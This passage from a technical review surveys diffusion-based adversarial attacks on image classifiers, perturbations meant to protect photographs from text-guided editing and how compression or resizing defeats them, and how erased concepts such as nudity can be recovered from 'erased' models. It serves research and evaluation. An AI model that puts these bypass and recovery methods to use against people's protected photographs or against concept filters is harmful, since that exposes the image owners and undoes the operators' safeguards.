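Here v_c is the guidance difference for the prompt, v_both is the guidance difference for a description that names both classes, ρ is its scale, and g is the averaged classifier gradient, rescaled to length 1. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, shifts the text guidance from the prompt towards the combined description. At some steps, NatADiff also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again, which can repair damage.

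Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per setting with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The intended wrong label was either a random class or the class whose name was most similar to the true one. Any wrong answer counts as an error, whether or not it matches the intended label.

| Method and wrong label | Errors, ResNet-50 | Average errors, eight other classifiers | FID |
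|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance, random | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 |
| Classifier guidance, similar | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

NatADiff transfers to other classifiers much better than classifier guidance alone. But the comparison doesn't include Stable Diffusion images made without any attack. With plain classifier guidance and random labels, the other classifiers had error rates of 31 to 35 per cent, whichever of three surrogate classifiers supplied the gradient. Some of those errors may have occurred because the images never clearly showed the right ImageNet category. The 5.7 per cent average error on real photographs doesn't rule this out.

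The claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely also depends on the labels used. FID was measured against ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. NatADiff was closer to this collection than classifier guidance on all three surrogates with random labels, but further away on two of the three with similar labels.

### A hierarchical attack without a prompt

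In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (AAAI, 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the prompt itself is a weakness in such attacks. Earlier methods usually change one state, often the starting noise, and let CFG guide the rest of the trajectory. Wang and colleagues argue that if the prompt is ambiguous or conflicts with the image, CFG pushes the states away from those the denoiser was trained on, and the errors accumulate.

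Their method, HAM, inverts a photograph partway and changes the state at every step on the way back:

1. It simulates the remaining steps, classifies the resulting image and computes how a change to the current state would affect the classifier's loss.
2. It combines this gradient with earlier ones, removes the part that lies along the predicted noise, and moves the state.
3. It resets the mean and variance of each latent channel to those of the undisturbed trajectory.
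4. It takes a denoising step without a prompt. In place of cross-attention to text, the network runs self-attention twice, so positions in the image exchange information only with each other.

Wang and colleagues report a 10 to 20 per cent relative improvement in transfer over DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based attack, but the gains fall in that range for only two of the four surrogates. The table gives the average success on the nine other classifiers. ACA, another earlier attack, alters the photograph much more.

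| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA | HAM | HAM's relative gain over DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.4% | 63.9% | 66.6% | 10% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 59.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.5% | 62.3% | 56.1% | 63% |
| Swin-B | 59.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% | 6% |

HAM's gains over DiffAttack range from 3.7 to 21.7 percentage points. ACA did better than HAM on Inception-v3 and roughly matched it on Swin-B. HAM has a clearer advantage over ACA in preserving the photograph. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, HAM scored 0.197 on LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the original (lower is better), compared with 0.725 for ACA.

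The ablation does not isolate CFG as the cause of the instability. It starts from a version of the attack that uses CFG and changes the state at every step. Replacing CFG with the double self-attention improved FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not by itself increase transfer, so the reported gain in transfer is not evidence against CFG. Transfer rose when Wang and colleagues added the combined and projected gradients, and resetting the mean and variance then improved both FID and transfer.

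The FID result shows that the replacement gives better pictures, but the swap simultaneously removes the text and the amplification by w and adds a second self-attention pass. Removing the amplification could alone explain much of the improvement, since a large guidance scale magnifies inversion errors. No test compares accurate prompts with ambiguous ones. A cleaner test would run the same attack with accurate, vague and wrong captions, each at w = 1 and at a high scale, and again with null text and the ordinary attention layers.

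### What happens as the adversarial scale grows

The clearest numbers come from Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. Their attack needs only the victim's output probabilities. It inverts a photograph over the last 5 of 20 steps. On the way back, it tries small random changes to each state, sees how the victim's probabilities respond, and moves the state in the direction that these responses suggest. An optional guidance term draws the denoiser towards a rival class:

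e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null) + s (e_rival − e_null)

The rival class is the wrong class to which the victim classifier currently assigns the highest probability, so it can change from step to step. The formula contains no classifier gradient. The adversarial guidance term has the same form as semantic guidance that adds a concept.

The next table shows results for the strongest version of the attack, which uses up to 120 queries per step, averaged over eleven victim classifiers. On the original photographs, the classifiers' accuracy was 89.4 per cent and the FID was 57.8.

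| Rival-class scale s | Victims' accuracy | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| 1.5 | 7.9% | 63.0 | 0.132 |
| 2.5 | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

Raising the guidance scale makes the attack more successful but reduces image quality and similarity to the original, and this trade-off worsens as the scale grows. The first increase lowers classifier accuracy by 4.2 points and raises the FID by 3.4, while the second lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points and raises the FID by 4.4.

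Changing the latent directly accounts for most of the attack's effect, while rival-class guidance adds less and degrades image quality more. With no rival-class term and 60 queries per step, Chen and colleagues raised the limit on each change to the latent from 0.02 to 0.1. Accuracy on two victim classifiers fell from 78.9 to 22.4 per cent, while the FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. Larger limits brought no further gain.

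They also tried searching for a small change to the prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent the prompt) that makes the victim more likely to err, without naming a rival class. With 60 queries per step on the state, this left accuracy at 15.4 per cent with an FID of 60.1, compared with 14.6 per cent and 62.8 for a rival-class scale of 1.5. It needed almost twice as many queries in total. Using a similar total on the state alone gave better results than either, with accuracy at 12.1 per cent and an FID of 59.6.

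ScoreAdv adds the classifier's gradient, multiplied by an adversarial scale, to the state after each guided step. Huang and Tang likewise report that a larger scale makes the attack more successful, but too large a scale degrades the image. At their chosen scale of 0.3, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 97.6 per cent of the time and nine other classifiers 51.2 per cent on average, with an FID of 44.9. Their diffusion model takes a class label instead of a written prompt, so the results provide little evidence about text guidance. ScoreAdv also adjusts the starting noise between repeated generations, so its success does not come from the guidance term alone.

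For NatADiff, the scale s depends on the classifier under attack, and μ stayed at 0.2 because larger values sometimes put the wrong class into the picture. Guidance worked least well with random labels and ViT-H, the largest classifier in the study, as the surrogate. The FID was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for similar labels, yet the error rate on the other classifiers was higher, at 70.0 against 66.0 per cent. Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible artefacts that inflate the success rate.

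Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Huang and Tang report that NatADiff, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, succeeds 18.7 per cent of the time on Inception-v3 and 6.6 per cent on ViT-B, while Collins and colleagues report 60 to 68 per cent on Inception-v3. The difference may be because Huang and Tang count only images classified as the chosen wrong label, while Collins and colleagues count any error. When Chen and colleagues ran NatADiff and also counted any error, the classifiers they attacked were wrong 65.7 per cent of the time.

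### Whether the classifier has really made a mistake

An attack that makes an image look more like a dog may produce a picture of a dog, in which case a classifier that answers "dog" is right. The guidance formulas make this a serious possibility. Chen and colleagues use a guidance scale of 2.5 for the prompt, so the rival class has the same scale as the true class when its own scale, s, is 2.5. NatADiff is designed to add features of the wrong class.

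An ablation by Chen and colleagues gives indirect evidence against the objection, at least at moderate strength. With a rival-class scale of 1.5 and no other change to the states, ResNet-50 still recognised the original class in 85.2 per cent of images and ViT-B in 88.8 per cent. These figures should have been much lower if guidance at this scale regularly replaced the object. The ablation does not cover s = 2.5, and guidance combined with the other changes to the states could still replace the object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a large scale can introduce features of the rival class. They compare the results with the original photographs on seven measures of similarity, but report no human judgement of which class the pictures show.

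In a two-dimensional toy example, rival-class guidance fooled the classifier in all 100 runs, compared with 10 for state changes alone. But the count is based only on the classifier's decision, so some of the successes may be points that had truly moved into another class. This could have been checked, because the data come from three known Gaussian clusters and the most probable class of every point can be computed.

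Huang and Tang also rely on image measures and report no human check. When the attacker supplies a reference photograph, their method, ScoreAdv, blends it into each state, most strongly in the regions the classifier uses most to recognize the true class. This should help keep the original object in place. Wang and colleagues evaluate HAM with FID and LPIPS. Its low LPIPS makes a wholesale change of object unlikely, but a small change can turn one class into another when the two differ only in a detail.

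Collins and colleagues address the objection most directly, by keeping μ low and including a user study. Their main success rates still count every misclassified image, whatever people see in it. Human checks can lower such rates considerably, as they did when Liu and colleagues searched for starting noises that cause failures. The problem is hardest when the wrong label is a class similar to the correct one, which is also where NatADiff usually transfers best. Collins and colleagues note that the errors can be as subtle as confusing two dog breeds. A picture that combines features of both breeds may have no clear correct label, even for an expert.

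## Can a protected photograph make a text-guided edit fail?

The owner of a photograph can spoil text-guided edits of it by faintly altering the file before publishing it, at least when the editing tool closely resembles the one the owner prepared for. Researchers often call this immunisation. The owner wants the diffusion model itself to fail but can reach its intermediate states only through the altered file, whereas the attacker in the previous section ran the model and wanted to fool a separate classifier.

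If x is the photograph and δ is the perturbation, the owner looks for

δ* = argmax L(h(x + δ)), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here h is something the model computes from the photograph, such as its latent or the finished edit. L measures how bad that result is for the person editing, and ε limits the change δ so that it stays faint. With ε = 16/255, no colour value moves by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Most methods search for δ with projected gradient descent and differ mainly in their choice of h and L.

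### What the perturbation aims at

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) proposed two versions of PhotoGuard. The encoder version brings the photograph's latent close to the latent of a plain grey picture. The editing model then has little information about the original, but the prompt still affects the result. When Salman and colleagues used a prompt about a wedding to edit a protected photograph of two men, the result had visible artefacts, but the men wore wedding suits. The other version targets the whole editing process and pushes the finished picture towards a grey image or random noise, so the perturbation has to counteract the prompt as well. In the same example, this version produced a picture without the suits.

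The whole-edit version has to pass the gradient back through every denoising step. This exceeded the memory of a 40 GB graphics card, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. SSIM was 0.75 when they added only random noise of the same strength, 0.58 with the encoder version and 0.50 with the whole-edit version. For each photograph, they found a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it does not show how often someone who tries several seeds on the protected copy would get a usable picture.

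*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) attacks the early denoising steps of inpainting models. The editor marks a region to keep, often a face, and the model draws everything else. The model receives the marked part of the photograph as a separate input alongside the noisy state. An ordinary diffusion model starts with coarse shapes, but the researchers observed that an inpainting model draws the details of the kept region at the first step, probably because its training rewards copying that region. They therefore perturb the photograph to make the first noise prediction as large as possible. Each update to the perturbation needs only one run of the denoiser, and 11 seconds of computation disrupted edits about as much as 90 seconds of PhotoGuard.

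Models that denoise pixels directly have no encoder to attack, and protections designed for latent models work poorly on them. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead targets the bottleneck of the U-Net, where Kwon and colleagues had found that changing the activations changes a picture's meaning. Its method, AtkPDM, adds noise to the original and the protected copy, runs both through the denoiser, and adjusts the protected copy to increase the difference between their bottleneck activations. On three models that take no prompt, AtkPDM disrupted edits more, and damaged the photographs less, than two earlier protections did.

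The evidence is weaker for pixel-based models that do take a prompt. On DeepFloyd IF, the version of AtkPDM that best preserves the photograph changed the edits by only 0.10 on LPIPS, the measure of perceptual difference, while an earlier protection called Diff-Protect changed them by 0.36. But Diff-Protect also altered the photographs by 0.46, compared with 0.06 for AtkPDM. Shih and colleagues did not compare the two methods using equally visible perturbations, so it is unclear whether a faint perturbation can reliably stop a prompted edit on such a model.

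### Attacking the inversion path

Many editing tools begin by inverting the photograph. *DIA* argues that earlier protections do poorly against these tools because those protections disrupt single steps or the encoder, and the remaining steps can repair the damage. Its two variants optimise over the whole chain of steps. DIA-PT pushes the noise recovered by inversion as far as possible from the encoded photograph. DIA-R inverts the photograph, regenerates it and makes the reconstruction as unlike the original as possible. To save memory, both variants compute the gradient one step at a time.

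The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 700 pictures with matching edit instructions. It compared DIA with five earlier protections across nine pairings of four inversion methods and five editing methods. PhotoGuard, Glaze and PID disturb the encoded picture or similar features. AdvDM raises the denoiser's error at randomly chosen noise levels, and SDS uses an approximation of the denoiser's gradient that takes less compute. The table shows the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and its prompt, so a lower value means the edit follows the prompt less.

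| Inversion | Editing method | Unprotected | Best earlier protection | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | DDIM | 25.7 | 21.2 (PID) | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM | MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.3 (AdvDM) | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| DDIM | PnP | 26.1 | 23.3 (AdvDM) | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 (PhotoGuard) | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Null-text | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.6 | 23.7 (AdvDM) | 23.2 | 22.3 |
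| Null-text | Proximal Guidance | 24.8 | 21.4 (AdvDM) | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| Negative-prompt | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 19.0 (AdvDM) | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Negative-prompt | Proximal Guidance | 25.2 | 18.8 (AdvDM) | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Direct | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 25.8 (SDS) | 26.1 | 26.3 |

DIA-R lowered the similarity in seven of the nine pairings, by 2.2 to 10.4 points. Both variants beat every earlier protection in six pairings. PID did better on plain DDIM editing, but it left the most visible noise of all the methods.

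None of the protections made a real difference in the other two pairings. *DIA* reports that these pairings edit so aggressively that they lose much of the original even when the photograph is unprotected. The prompt then determines most of the picture, so the perturbation can change little. Such an edit is of little use to a stranger who wants to put a particular person into a new scene. Measuring similarity to the prompt is therefore not enough, because an owner also cares whether the subject is still recognisable.

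CLIP can also give a badly distorted picture a high score, so the study measured how well the edits preserved the parts of the picture they were supposed to leave alone. Averaged over all pairings, SSIM in those parts fell from 0.81 without protection to 0.57 with DIA-PT and 0.59 with DIA-R. AdvDM also reached 0.59, so DIA's advantage over the best earlier method is smaller on this measure. None of these scores measures how many edits would still have fooled a viewer.

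### What the owner cannot know

The owner publishes the protected photograph once, but a stranger can try to edit it repeatedly and choose the model, prompt, mask, guidance scale and number of steps. A perturbation that works against one combination of these settings may fail against another.

The choice of target determines which of these unknowns matter. An encoder attack does not depend on the prompt or the guidance scale, because the editing tool encodes the photograph before it uses either. It needs only the right encoder, which several models may share. But as the PhotoGuard example shows, the prompt still influences the edit, whatever the encoder outputs. A whole-edit attack can suppress the prompt's effect, but its gradient depends on settings that the stranger will choose later, including the guidance scale. Salman and colleagues ran their edits only at a scale of 7.5, so their results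 don't show what happens at other scales.

Protection can weaken considerably when the editor's mask differs even slightly from the one used to compute it. Choi, Lee and colleagues tested 42 pictures with five masks and ten prompts each. They computed the protection for one mask and then tried the other four, which marked roughly the same region. Their main measure compares the change in the picture with the change described in the prompt, and unprotected pictures scored about 24 on it. PhotoGuard lowered this score by 3.23 points with the original mask but by only 0.99 with the new ones. DiffusionGuard, which varies the mask's outline during optimisation, lowered it by 5.45 and 2.45 points respectively. Varying the mask helps, but DiffusionGuard still lost more than half its effect with the new masks.

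The protection also weakens when the editing tool uses more steps. DIA computes its perturbation with 10 steps. In a test on 140 pictures, *DIA* found that DIA-PT lowered the similarity to the prompt by 4.9 points when the editing tool used 20 steps, 2.5 points with 50 and 1.5 points with 1,000. *DIA* suggests that a disturbance does less harm in a smaller step and that later steps have more opportunity to correct it. A stranger who chooses a slower, higher-quality setting can therefore weaken the protection without knowing that the photograph is protected.

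Even resizing can defeat a perturbation. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that people share photographs of 10 megapixels or more, which editing tools shrink to between about 0.25 and 4 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photograph can therefore lose about 40 to 85 per cent of its width and height. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes fine patterns first. If a perturbation resembles random noise, reducing each side by a factor of 4 leaves only a sixteenth of its energy. In a test on 2-megapixel photographs, a full-resolution perturbation changed the edits by 0.157 on LPIPS without resizing, but by only 0.044 when each side shrank to a third.

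Computing the perturbation on a smaller copy moves its energy into coarser patterns, which survive better, but it works well only near the size of that copy. A common remedy for unknown conditions is to draw a condition at random for each update and maximise the average effect. This can leave gaps. Suppose one perturbation has effects of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 at three sizes, and another has 0.35 at all three. The first has the higher average, 0.37, but leaves the photograph almost unprotected at one size. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise the smallest effect over the whole range of sizes:

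max over δ of [ min over s of D_s(δ) ]

D_s(δ) is the relative change in the photograph's latent after the tool shrinks each side by the factor s. Checking every size at each update would be slow, so the SRIM method mostly uses the size at which the protection is currently weakest. On FLUX.2 editing models, SRIM's smallest effect across the sizes was 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the strongest published protection.

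SRIM handles one unknown well, but it still needs access to the encoder of the editor's model family. That access is realistic for open models, whose encoders are public, but much less so for a commercial editor that keeps its encoder private. Another limitation is that SRIM optimises the change in the latent, which only partly predicts the damage to the edit. When Guo and colleagues added noise of different coarseness, the coarsest noise changed the edits most, while somewhat finer noise changed the latent most.

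### Durability

The main dispute is about whether the protection still works if someone processes the photograph before editing it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular tools, some with millions of downloads, that artists use to keep their style from being imitated. They found that simple, widely available image processing greatly weakened the protections, and concluded from a user study that people can easily bypass all of them. In their view, the tools give artists a false sense of security. The study covers style imitation, not edits to a single photograph, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to PhotoGuard or DIA.

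But *DIA* tried one of the removal methods from that work on single photographs, with much the same result. For plain DDIM editing, DIA-R lowered the similarity to the prompt from 25.7 to 23.5. The similarity was 23.7 after light JPEG compression, 25.0 after stronger compression, and 25.6 after the removal method. All six protections tested scored between 25.5 and 25.6 after removal. They also scored nearly the same on the other measures, which suggests that the processing itself caused the small remaining difference from unprotected pictures. The study describes its method as robust to most purification, but these numbers support that only for mild treatments. Elsewhere it acknowledges that image protections in general are vulnerable to purification.

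SDS was an exception under compression. Its similarity score stayed at 24.2 at all three levels, probably because it leaves a coarse pattern that JPEG preserves. This fits the findings on resizing. The coarse pattern is also easier to see, so an owner may have to choose between a faint perturbation and a durable one. Guo and colleagues report progress on this trade-off, since SRIM outperformed other methods with a quarter of their perturbation limit and remained the strongest after purification. The strongest method may still fail to stop the edit, so a comparison with unprotected photographs put through the same purification would be more informative.

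Without such a comparison, other claims of durability are hard to judge. Choi, Lee and colleagues report that DiffusionGuard usually remains the best or second-best protection after compression, cropping and other processing. Under stronger compression and with new masks, however, its score on their main measure was within 0.2 points of every other protection's, and they give no score for unprotected pictures after compression. Shih and colleagues found that cropping and resizing increased AtkPDM's effect from 0.33 to 0.42 on LPIPS, but cropping itself changes a picture and may account for part of that increase.

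New models are a further difficulty because a published photograph stays online while the models change. DIA's perturbations, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept some of their effect on versions 2.0 and 2.1. DIA-R's drop in similarity shrank from 2.2 points to 1.6 and 2.1 respectively, and DIA-PT's from 2.2 to 0.6 and 1.1. These models are closely related by current standards. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports that all the protections it tested, including its own, tended to do worse on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer as its denoiser, than on models with a U-Net. The stronger results on FLUX.2 are consistent with this, because Guo and colleagues had access to the encoder of the model family they targeted.

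Salman and colleagues foresaw both problems in 2023. They conceded that cropping, filters or rotation might remove the effect, and hoped that research on more robust perturbations would help. They also accepted that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to future models. They aimed only to make misuse harder, since a determined person can always use ordinary photo-editing software. This is a fair defence of an imperfect protection, but it depends on how much effort removal takes. If a tool can remove the perturbation automatically with one routine processing step, the protection adds little effort.

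They propose that, in the long term, developers of image models offer immunisation themselves and train each new model to fail on photographs that carry the existing perturbations. Owners would no longer have to guess which model a stranger will use. But the proposal requires lasting cooperation from every major developer, and it would do little about open models that people have already downloaded or later retrain to ignore the perturbations.

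## Does erasing a concept remove it from the model or only from the reach of the prompt?

Concept erasure is meant to hold even for people who run the model on their own machines. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later co-wrote a study suggesting that this method and several others leave much of the concept in the model. How much remains depends on whether an edit changes only the effect of the concept's name or also how the denoiser treats images of the concept.

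### ESD and its training target

The 2023 method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It uses the argument behind CFG with the sign reversed. The aim is to sample from p(z) / p(c | z)^η, where c is the concept and η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking gradients and converting them to noise predictions gives a target for the edited model's prediction under the concept's name:

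target = e_null − η (e_con − e_null)

Both predictions on the right side of the equation come from a frozen copy of the original model. With e_null = 0.2, e_con = 0.5 and η = 1, the target is −0.1. At w = 7.5, CFG amplifies the reversed difference and gives a guided prediction of 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 from the original model. If training reaches the target and leaves the null-text prediction unchanged, prompting the edited model with the concept's name has the same effect as guiding the original model away from the concept with a scale of 7.5.

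The ESD-x version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model, while ESD-u changes the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x affected mainly pictures whose prompts named him, but ESD-u also removed parts of the style from other artists' pictures. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for content that can appear without being named in the prompt. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to alter pictures of other things.

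ESD trains on states that the model being edited generates when prompted with the concept's name. These states show the concept at first but presumably show it less as the erasure takes hold, so later training covers few states in which the concept is visible. An attacker who supplies such a state therefore gets predictions that the training hardly changed.

### UCE and its closed-form edit

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced a few months later, involves no training. It changes the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into the keys and values of cross-attention. For each text embedding c_i to erase, someone chooses a new output v_i. For each embedding c_j to preserve, the output should stay the same. The new matrix W minimises

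Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. One way to erase an artist's style is to set v_i to the old output for a general word such as "art". To weaken a concept without replacing it, v_i is set to the old output for null text.

Because W is linear, an edit also affects similar embeddings. Suppose the erased artist's embedding is (1, 0), a preserved artist's is (0, 1), and a third artist, on neither list, has (0.8, 0.6). After the edit, the third artist's output is 0.8 times the erased artist's new output plus 0.6 times the preserved artist's old one, which removes much of the third artist's style too. A long list of preserved concepts limits this effect only up to a point. In a test of UCE with 1,000 artists, some were erased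 and the rest preserved. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1 and the FID rose from 14.5 to 15.1. With 500 erased, the CLIP score was 21.1 and the FID was 72.4.

ESD and UCE are still standard baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE because it needs no retraining and works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests against both.

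### When the prompt has the same effect as null text

According to *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods share the principle of mapping the unwanted concept to a fixed neutral concept or an empty prompt. If an edit that targets the empty prompt works perfectly, e_text equals e_null at every state. The guidance difference is then zero, as it is for an empty prompt, so the guidance scale has no effect. The text no longer moves the sampler towards the concept, or away from it. The sampler follows the null-text prediction, which covers everything the model has learned, including the concept.

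In the one-dimensional example with a cat at +1 and a car at −1, erasing "cat" in this way leaves the prompt "cat" with no effect. From a state of +1 at noise variance 1, the clean estimate is 0.76 at any guidance scale, and the sampler finishes with a cat, whereas from −1 it finishes with a car. Half of all generations still show cats because half of the example's data are cats. A real model has learned thousands of subjects, so random starting noise rarely leads to any particular one, such as a church. After "church" is erased, the prompt would therefore seldom produce a church even if the denoiser treated pictures of churches exactly as before, so a low rate of churches under the plain prompt is weak evidence of removal.

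Real edits only approximate this case. UCE edits the embeddings of the concept's name, but the rest of the prompt still differs from null text.

ESD's target pushes away from the erased concept, but like any fixed negative direction, it pushes least where the concept is already present. If "car" is the erased concept and the state is −1 at a noise variance of 0.25, a scale of 7.5 moves the clean estimate only from −0.9993 to −0.994. Even a perfectly trained ESD model should therefore finish generating a car if it is given a state that already contains one, late enough in denoising.

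### Gradient ascent, AdvUnlearn and STEREO

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It takes captioned pictures of the concept, adds noise, and changes the weights to increase the denoiser's error, ‖ε − e‖². It acts directly on states that contain the concept, whereas ESD and UCE specify how the model should respond to a text. The error has no upper limit, so training must stop before it ruins the whole model.

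Other methods start from the finding that adversarial prompts can bring back an erased concept. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between attack and repair. The attack step searches for a slightly altered prompt that brings the edited model's prediction close to the original model's prediction for the concept. The repair step then applies ESD's loss to that prompt as well.

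In a test on nudity, applying this training directly to ESD lowered the ASR from 73.2 to 43.5 per cent but raised the FID from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a set of ordinary prompts. They also found that training the text encoder gave a better balance between ASR and FID than training the U-Net denoiser. If only the text encoder changes, the denoiser keeps all its weights, so the training cannot have removed the concept from it. AdvUnlearn can still make the concept hard to reach through text, which may be enough for an operator whose users only type prompts.

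STEREO, by Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), searches for weaknesses and erases the concept in separate stages. The first stage uses adversarial training. The second is a single round of fine-tuning, with an objective built around an anchor concept to limit damage to the model's other abilities. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that STEREO withstands an attack that defeats several other methods, though STEREO also reduces image quality.

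### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which an edit can stop a model from drawing a concept. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) favours samples with a high p(z) · p(c | z)^w. Guidance-based avoidance changes p(c | z), so that the prompt produces something else. Destruction-based removal leaves guidance intact and lowers p(z), the unconditional likelihood, for the concept, possibly to zero. Avoidance can therefore fail against anyone who reaches the concept without relying on the text prompt.

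To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase 13 concepts: ten objects, such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They tested seven methods, two of which this report has not yet described in detail. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original. RECE makes closed-form edits like UCE's, then repeatedly finds an embedding that still produces the concept and erases that too.

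In the most informative test, diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps. The erased model then takes over the intermediate state and finishes the picture. An image classifier decides whether the result shows the object. (For the three styles Lu and colleagues relied on CLIP similarity, so the percentages here concern objects.)

| Method | Plain prompt | Original model runs 5 steps | Original model runs 10 steps |
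|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

When the unedited model runs all the steps, the classifier recognises the object in 78.0 per cent of images. Under the plain prompt, all seven edits look successful and differ by less than 5 percentage points. After a handover at step 10, they differ by 59 percentage points. UCE does worst, finishing the object about 80 per cent as often as the unedited model. The formula predicts this result, because Lu and colleagues ran UCE with null text as the target, which should make the guidance difference close to zero.

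STEREO has the best score under the plain prompt and resists the early handover, but its rate rises almost sevenfold between steps 5 and 10. Lu and colleagues accept that the two categories are not absolute and mention that STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either.

ESD's results also rise with a later handover, as expected from a negative direction that fades near the concept. Still, 37.8 per cent after only five steps is high for an edit meant to push the model away from the concept. The training states may partly explain this, and so may the amount of training. Gandikota and colleagues originally trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Lu and colleagues used 200 steps at 0.00002. With a common optimiser such as Adam, the number of steps times the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move. This product is 0.01 in the original study, 0.004 in the later one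 and 0.02 in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. Models called ESD have thus been edited to quite different degrees, and a longer run might have left fewer objects for the completion test to detect.

Tests with adversarial text agree only in part. Textual inversion, which learns a new word embedding that reproduces given pictures, brought the object back in 71.2 per cent of images for UCE, 65.9 for ESD-x and 58.2 for RECE, but in at most 6.3 per cent for STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent. UnlearnDiffAtk, which attacks the wording of the prompt, succeeded in only 7.2 per cent of cases for RECE and 3.7 for STEREO. Used alone, that attack would make RECE look nearly as robust as STEREO, even though RECE's rate in the completion test is 45.4 per cent.

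The images that replace the concept offer another clue. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each edit and examined what the model generated from the concept's name. With ESD, the images switched rather abruptly to a variety of other subjects. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded step by step and shifted towards a neighbouring one. One would expect ESD's variety if the prompt had come to act like null text, which favours no particular subject. However, this comparison relies on visual inspection, so it supports the distinction less firmly than the counts do.

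Image inputs and further fine-tuning can also bring erased concepts back.

### Does the state already contain the object?

Lu and colleagues infer that models edited with UCE or ESD still encode the concept and only weakly guide generation away from it. But in the completion test, the original model produces the intermediate state that the edited model finishes. Li and Chen's car experiment suggests that coarse features may be fixed as early as step 5 of 50. A state at step 10 could well contain the outline of a church, clear enough for any competent denoiser to finish, perhaps even one that was not trained on images of churches. The edited model might then contribute only a general ability to remove noise from images.

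Gradient ascent's 3.2 per cent answers part of this objection, because it shows that the state doesn't determine the result regardless of which model finishes it. But gradient ascent deliberately increased the denoiser's error on noisy pictures of the erased object, and the completion test uses almost the same kind of input. The method may have taught the model to spoil pictures of churches. A model that had never learned about churches might do better at finishing them.

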